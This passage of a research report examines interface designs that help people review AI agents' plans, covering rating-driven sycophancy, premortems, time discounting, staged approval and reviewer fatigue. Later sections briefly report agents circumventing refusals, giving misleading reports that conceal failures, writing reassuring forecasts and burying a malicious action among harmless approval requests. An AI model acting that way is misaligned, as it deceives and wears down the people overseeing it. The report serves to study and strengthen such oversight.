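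OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, recognized the problem by Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings, so their exact contribution is unknown. The quick discovery also depended on flattery being visible in the answers. Two days of monitoring would not reveal that an agent had started to propose steps that would lead to losses eight months later.

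### Ratings and regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied real conversations with Claude to look for conflicts between people's immediate approval and their longer-term interests. They used AI models to find conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations sampled.

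The comparison with approval used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems had a higher share of positive ratings than average. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that someone had actually acted against their values. In some of those conversations, people had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, and came back to say things like "I regretted it instantly".

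The comparison uses different conversations instead of following the same people before and after an outcome, so the difference in ratings may not reflect only the gap between foresight and hindsight. The researchers also used expressions of regret to identify the actions that went wrong, so low ratings in that group partly result from how they defined it. People who regretted something but didn't tell Claude would not appear in that group.

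Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs still had above-average ratings. Most of those people still expressed the beliefs afterward, even though some had ended relationships or lost money. Hindsight makes a rating more accurate only if the person recognizes what went wrong. Likewise, a reviewer who never learned why the company failed its audit might still rate the storage plan highly in month 9.

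High ratings for risky conversations do not necessarily make a model trained on them worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers of this kind, generated up to 32 answers to each, and selected the ones that a standard model of human preferences scored highest. The selected answers were about as likely to be harmful as the rest. The preference model was trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset users' short-term preferences, but it still did not reliably give harmful answers lower scores.

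Later work mostly develops the argument without repeating the comparison. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues argue that developers wrongly treat what users prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made the doctors more productive early on, while their expertise gradually declined. A rating in the first week could have captured the gains, but it would have come too early to show the decline.

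Long-term effects are difficult to measure, however. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns against treating approval, increased use and later harm as the same thing. It describes a four-week chatbot study in which people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the randomly assigned conditions made no significant difference. Heavy use may therefore have been a symptom of people's problems rather than a cause. In the experiment reported in *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers asked people directly about regret and found no significant difference between those who used a personalized chatbot and those who used an ordinary one. The experiment did not compare training methods, so it does not contradict Liang and colleagues, but it shows that a plausible worry about later regret may turn out to be wrong.

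*Position* (2026), a paper on AI and well-being, notes that immediate ratings remain attractive to developers because they are cheap and easy to use in training. They are also fast. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year. At that pace, a developer that waited until month 8 to ask whether step 6 had been a good idea might have updated the model three times before getting an answer.

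## Interface designs that might correct the errors

A company that cannot wait until month 8 to learn whether step 6 was right can still change what the reviewer sees and does before approving it. The right change depends on the reviewer's mistake. A reviewer who has never heard of the audit needs information, but one who knows about it and gives it too little weight needs a different change. Researchers have tried most of the designs below on other tasks, such as choosing between sums of money or checking a project plan, so we can usually only infer their value for reviewing an agent's plan.

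### Making late effects concrete

If late consequences seem too abstract, the obvious remedy is to describe them in personal detail. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool that does this. Each person first answers questions about their circumstances. One AI model then writes the opening of a story about their life after a future event, another forecasts how the event would affect them, and a third turns both into a plot. The person continues the story, and a fourth model suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

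The team ran two experiments. One had 1,007 participants and was about cuts to science funding. Participants using the tool wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The other had 894 participants and was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the subject, and another used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Everyone then rated how close the risk felt to their own lives and answered questions about policy. The table gives the tool's effects in standard deviations.

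| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, against the expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The tool reliably made risks feel closer, but its effect on what people supported varied widely. The comparison with the expert-written story is also imperfect. For science funding, that story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, so it differed from the participants' own stories in more than who wrote it.

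A reviewer can feel closer to a risk without judging it more accurately, and Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test whether anyone's forecasts improved. Step 6, for example, would save $72,000 but could lead to a $400,000 loss, so the reviewer should approve it only if the chance of a loss is below 18%. A vivid story about the failed audit would read the same whether that chance was 2% or 20%. At 2%, a reviewer who rejected the step because of the story would give up an expected gain of $64,000.

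The tool may have changed attitudes by informing people rather than by making them think less abstractly. In Calderon and colleagues' multilab study, much larger changes in felt distance hardly affected abstraction. Participants in the satellite experiment often said they had learned that they relied on satellites for things like card payments. In the science funding experiment, the tool changed attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the expert-written story among people who knew little about the subject, but hardly at all among the rest. By analogy, a reviewer who has never been through an audit might learn something from writing about one, but an experienced compliance officer probably would not.

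People spent six or seven minutes writing each story. Doing this for all 18 steps of the storage plan would take about two hours, so a company would have to reserve it for one or two consequences. A quicker alternative would be to print two sentences next to step 6: "On 31 August the auditors ask for February's access logs. The company deleted them in April." The experiments do not show how well a short, ready-made description would work.

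### Finding drawbacks that the plan leaves out

One way to find missing drawbacks is to break a vague question into specific ones, which psychologists call unpacking. The interface would ask whether auditors, lawyers, security staff investigating a break-in, or customers disputing a bill have needed old logs before, rather than whether shorter log retention could cause trouble. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) includes this technique among its tools for experts. It cites a 1975 suggestion that smaller tasks may improve an expert's final estimate, but does not test the suggestion.

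Unpacking also tends to raise estimates, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in the 1990s. A reviewer might put the chance of "some problem with missing logs" at 10%, but then estimate 8% for auditors, 5% for lawyers and 4% for security staff, which adds up to 17% if the problems never overlap. The higher figure is better if the reviewer had forgotten the lawyers, but worse if the small numbers are guesses made out of reluctance to put zero. Unpacking is therefore safer for finding consequences than for estimating their likelihood.

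A premortem asks people to imagine that a plan has already failed and to explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized it in 2007 as a meeting in which the leader announces that the project has failed badly and everyone writes down reasons alone. They then take turns reading their reasons aloud, and the manager revises the plan.

Klein cited a 1989 experiment as evidence that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the experiment gave about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good.

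Collins also describes an experiment that did assess quality. Teams drawn from 101 experienced program managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Experts scored their answers without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that did a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at finding the rare, serious problems that the planners of the real project had missed. This is the best evidence that a premortem might help a reviewer think of the audit, although the teams were specialists with plenty of time.

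Smaller studies mostly measured confidence. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students evaluated a university's response to a security breach. Their confidence in the plan fell more after a premortem than after an unrelated task or imagining success (*d* = 0.81). In a second experiment with 43 students, those working in groups did not differ significantly from those working alone. This is mildly encouraging for a lone reviewer, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference.

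*Improving Planning*, a thesis, comes closer to measuring results. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets completed six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with the standard military method of checking a plan. They committed fewer fouls with the premortem and took no longer. The premortem had less of an advantage over simply asking for the worst case, since people gave more reasons for failure with it in one of two experiments and about the same number in the other.

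People may find reasons a plan could fail and still not act on them. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports studies of 2,345 people who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but people blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and did no more to improve their results. A reviewer could explain the failed audit by imagining an unusually strict auditor, and then approve step 6 anyway. For each reason, the interface could ask which step the reviewer would change, but nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

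Asking people why they might be wrong can also improve their estimates. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes an experiment by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig in which people answered factual questions, considered why their answers might be wrong, and answered again. Combining the two answers improved accuracy about ten times as much as when people just answered twice. If a reviewer first put the audit risk at 5% and then at 15%, the average would be 10%, which is closer to the true 20% but still too low to change the verdict on step 6.

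One experiment tried similar questions on people reviewing AI plans. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested 214 people on five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. After reading each plan, one group named an assumption behind a step, and another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked to proceed.

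The group that considered a failed step accepted faulty work most often, and the group that named an assumption accepted it least often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the question about assumptions. However, when they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, that question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question, the reverse of the raw result. The experiment therefore gives little reason to add either question to the storage plan. People rated the question about a failed step as more helpful, although it had no measurable benefit.

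Developers could instead have the agent look for failures before it writes the plan. *SIMMER* (2026) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 100 tasks. The prompt reduced latent failures, which do not show up immediately, by an average of 0.58 per plan. It also reduced irreversible failures from about 0.55 per plan to 0.37, though the true reduction could have been almost zero. This approach takes none of the reviewer's time, but many failures remain, and it only helps if the model knows about things like audits.

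Once the reviewer has found a drawback, the agent must act on the correction. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave agents pairs of plans that differed only in what to look up first, such as hotel ratings or prices. Changing this priority shifted the agents' choices by 60 to 99 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task. This is encouraging, although choosing what to look up is simpler than giving up a profitable step. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that agents look for another route when someone refuses a request. A reviewer who rejects step 6 should therefore explain that the company needs its logs for the audit, or the agent may find a different way to get rid of them.

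### Reducing impatience

An interface can show when a consequence will occur as a delay ("in eight months") or as a date ("on 31 August"). People tend to discount delayed outcomes less when they see dates. Keidel, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Association of temporal discounting with transdiagnostic symptom dimensions*, asked 731 Americans to make 27 choices between hypothetical sums, such as $14 now or $25 in 19 days. Each person made the choices twice, once with delays and once with dates. Dates reduced the typical *k*, the steepness of discounting, by about 35% (*g* = 0.25, interval 0.22 to 0.29).

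A reduction of that size would barely be enough to change the hyperbolic discounter's verdict on step 6 in the earlier calculation. With *k* reduced from 0.05 a month to 0.0325, the savings are worth about $63,100 and the expected loss about $63,500, so the reviewer rejects the step. But a reviewer who started with a *k* of 0.06 would still approve it. The calculation also assumes that dates affect large losses in the same way as gains of up to $85, an assumption the experiment did not test.

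In *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, 16 of 21 experiments that changed how people saw time reduced discounting. Most of the 21 changed how the delay was described. One team that failed to replicate the finding that dates reduce discounting had mixed dates and delays at random, while the other teams had kept them separate. If mixing was the cause, the interface should use dates throughout the plan. Dates may also help people in a hurry. *Building a Bridge into the Future* describes an experiment with 50 people in which time pressure made people discount more steeply when they saw delays, but not when they saw dates.

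In *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice*, Keidel, Schröder and colleagues (2024) found the effect again in 31 people while tracking their eye movements and scanning their brains, but described its mechanism as poorly understood. Designers can still use dates, which are easy to add and which the software only has to update if the plan starts late.

In episodic future thinking, a more demanding method, people imagine a specific event in their own future before they choose. The same systematic review found that it reduced discounting in 20 of 24 experiments. In one experiment in *The Value of Emotion*, 32 people chose the immediate reward 49% of the time normally and 39% after imagining pleasant future events.

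*Putting prospection into practice*, a review of methods, describes an experiment in which imagining neutral events worked about as well as imagining positive ones. The evidence on unpleasant events, which would include a failed audit, is mixed. *Episodic Future Thinking about Smoking-Related Illness* (Ruhi-Williams, King and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which imagining negative events reduced discounting and two in which it increased discounting.

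The reviewer may not need to imagine the audit. O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018, *Mix and Match*) had 160 people imagine either future or recent events. Imagining the future reduced discounting whether or not the timing of the events matched the delays in the choices. The interface could therefore ask the reviewer to describe something they look forward to at the end of August, such as a holiday, before they decide on step 6. This would take a minute or two per plan and probably become tiresome by the tenth plan of the week. These experiments mostly concern waiting for a larger reward, so they do not show that the exercise would make anyone weigh a late loss more heavily.

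### Adding up small harms

The simplest design for step 14 does the multiplication for the reviewer. Next to "20 seconds per user per week", the interface would show 50,000 users, 278 hours and $8,300, followed by the $2,000 that the step saves each week. This requires no psychological theory, but someone has to decide what an hour of a user's time is worth, and the reviewer should be able to see and change that figure.

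A large total alone may not help much. Respondents in the survey about drowning birds saw the total and still gave similar answers for 2,000 and 200,000 birds. A dollar figure is easier to use because the reviewer can compare it with the saving. A familiar unit might also help, such as describing 278 hours as the working week of about seven full-time employees. The saving and the loss must also cover the same period. An agent that compared a year of savings ($104,000) with a week of lost time ($8,300) would make a bad step look excellent without stating anything false.

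Side-by-side comparison can help people judge numbers that are hard to judge in isolation, such as how many entries a dictionary has. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the neat one or $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the neat one and $27 for the torn one.

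Similarly, a reviewer may not know whether 278 hours of waiting is a lot until they see a plan that causes none. The comparison below covers eight months, or about 35 weeks. The revised plan leaves out step 14 and shortens retention only for logs that auditors never request.

| | Agent's plan | Revised plan | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings from step 6 | $72,000 | $32,000 | $0 |
| Savings from step 14 | $70,000 | $0 | $0 |
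| Expected audit loss | −$80,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Users' lost time at $30 an hour | −$292,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | −$230,000 | $32,000 | $0 |

If the table included only the two rows of savings, the agent's plan would look more than four times as good as the revised one. A comparison therefore helps only if it includes the costs that the reviewer might neglect. The choice of plans matters too, because almost any plan looks good next to two poor ones. Comparison also takes more work, since the agent has to write several plans and the reviewer has to read them. A company could save time by comparing only the steps that differ.

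### Approving a step when it falls due

In staged approval, the reviewer approves the routine steps at the start and decides on each hard-to-reverse step just before the agent carries it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms already let agents pause before consequential actions. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can ask a person for a simple confirmation or hand over control so the person can change the details.

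Waiting gives the reviewer information that did not exist when the agent wrote the plan. For example, the auditors may have said by then which records they want. But staged approval shortens the time between the approval and the step without shortening the time between the step and its consequence. If step 6 is due in the first week, the audit is still almost eight months away when the reviewer decides.

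Splitting step 6 in two would work better. The agent could move old logs to a cheap archive immediately, then ask for permission to delete them after the audit. If the archive cost $2,000 a month (an invented figure), the company would save $7,000 a month instead of $9,000. It would have saved $56,000 by the end of month 8, without risking the $400,000 loss.

Asking an impatient reviewer later can make the decision worse. The hyperbolic discounter in the earlier example rejects step 6 a year before the plan starts but approves it when the start is imminent, because the first savings are then close. A rule written in advance against deleting audit records would protect the company from this change of mind.

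But rules written in advance have performed badly in practice. Even after Yan excluded people who joined the experiment in a later round, rule writers blocked unnecessary actions at a rate 25 percentage points lower (interval 10 to 40) than people who decided case by case. Only 16 of the remaining 94 people wrote rules, and most of the actions had immediate effects, so the result is weak evidence about impatience.

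The main cost of staged approval is more interruptions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that excessive and uninformative requests drive people to allow everything, because the alternative can be answering hundreds of them in a session. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled the trade-off. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on the number of requests so far (*n*) and on how many the reviewer can handle before tiring (*C*):

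*chance of catching it* = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*), for *n* above *C*, but never below 0.2

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to request *C*. If *C* is 25, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls to 80% by request 35 and to 20% by request 65. Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An AI model scored the risk of each action, and those above a threshold went to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through either because the model scored it too low or because the tired reviewer missed it.

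| Requests before the reviewer tires | Share of actions that it is safest to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, sending every action to the reviewer is always less safe than sending some of them. This follows from the model's assumption about how people tire, so, as Turan acknowledges, it is not evidence about real reviewers. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, but in Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The model's exact percentages therefore mean little, but it shows why a company should limit how many actions it sends for review.

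Suppose one person reviews 10 plans like the storage plan in a day. If each of the 18 steps needed separate approval, the reviewer would get 180 requests. With *C* at 25, Turan's formula gives the reviewer about a 40% chance of catching a bad step placed at random among them. If each plan produced only one request, for its least reversible step, the reviewer would get 10 requests, too few to cause tiring. An attacker could exploit a system that asks too often by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. With *C* at 25, such an attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the system sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions.

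The company still has to decide which steps need an approval request. Turan had an AI model classify the 125 actions as three different reviewers might. As the "pragmatic" reviewer, the model classified 87 as safe, and as the "cautious" one, only 45. A simple rule, such as requiring approval for every permanent deletion, would avoid some of these disagreements. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the request should show whether the action can be undone. A reviewer would learn more from "Permanently deletes 14 months of access logs" than from the name of a setting and its new value.

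### Who writes the forecast

Several of these designs need a forecast of what will happen after approval, and the easiest way to get one is usually to have the agent that wrote the plan produce it. Reviewers who rely on that forecast depend on the agent to expose the flaws in its own plan. If developers train the agent on reviewers' approvals, it may also learn to write reassuring forecasts.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behavior, including reports that concealed failures. The *Singapore Consensus* describes work at Google DeepMind on attacks that could show trusting reviewers harmless-looking summaries. Hossain and colleagues' consequence view avoided some of this danger by using a record of past actions, but no record of the month 8 audit exists yet.

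The company could get the most important numbers, the 20% chance and the $400,000, from its finance department instead of the agent. A separate AI model could look for objections without seeing the agent's arguments, but if it and the agent had similar training, they might overlook the same things.

Comparing the agent's forecasts with the results would help in the long run. Suppose the agent estimates a 5% chance of a loss for each of 20 similar but unrelated steps, and four of them lead to losses. If 5% were right, four or more losses would occur less than 2% of the time, so the company would have good reason to distrust the agent's forecasts. But it would have to wait at least eight months for the results, and it might replace the agent in the meantime.

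### Vivid harms and likelier ones

Making one harm vivid may distract the reviewer from others. Some of Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants complained that they had focused on their own troubles instead of the policy. In the science funding experiment, these comments made up about 13% of the substantive complaints about the tool. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, so details that helped some people imagine the event also gave others a reason to dismiss it.

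Imagining a failure may also make it seem more likely. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) repeated a classic experiment with 890 people and found that people who learned how an event had turned out judged that outcome more probable. In a premortem, people treat failure as a fact, so the effect might be similar. This is a guess, because they know the failure is imaginary.

In the storage plan, the audit makes a much better story than the waiting time because it has a date, strict officials and a large sum of money, while step 14 only has people looking at a screen for 20 seconds. But over eight months, step 14 costs users and the company about $222,000 after subtracting the savings, nearly 28 times the expected $8,000 cost of step 6. A reviewer who focused only on the audit would prevent the smaller loss but approve the larger one.

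To avoid this, the interface could show the expected cost of every step before any scenarios, and use scenarios only for the steps with the highest expected cost. It could also describe outcomes in proportion to their likelihood. For step 6, that would mean four short accounts of a successful audit for each account of a failed one, which would be duller but more accurate.

### Designs that do not depend on construal level

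Calderon and colleagues found that distance hardly affects how abstractly people think. Even if this is right, most of these designs still have some use, because they supply missing facts, do arithmetic or change the timing of a decision. Calendar dates and totals are the obvious ones to try first, since they take the reviewer almost no time. Personal scenarios would lose the most value, because their main purpose is to counteract abstraction.

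| Design | Mistake it targets | Still worth using if construal effects are near zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal scenarios | Picturing late effects too abstractly | Only for revealing consequences that the reviewer does not know about |
| Unpacking | Overlooking drawbacks | Yes, for finding consequences but not for estimating their likelihood |
| Premortem | Overlooking drawbacks | Yes, for plans with high stakes, if someone then changes the plan |
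| Calendar dates | Discounting late effects | Yes, although the evidence comes from small gains |
| Imagining future events | Discounting late effects | Perhaps, but the evidence on losses and unpleasant events is weak |
| Totals beside per-person figures | Neglecting the number of people affected | Yes, if they cover the same period as the savings |
| Side-by-side plans | Misjudging numbers seen in isolation | Yes, if the comparison includes all the main costs |
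| Staged approval | Deciding before the facts are available | Yes, for the few steps that are hard to reverse |
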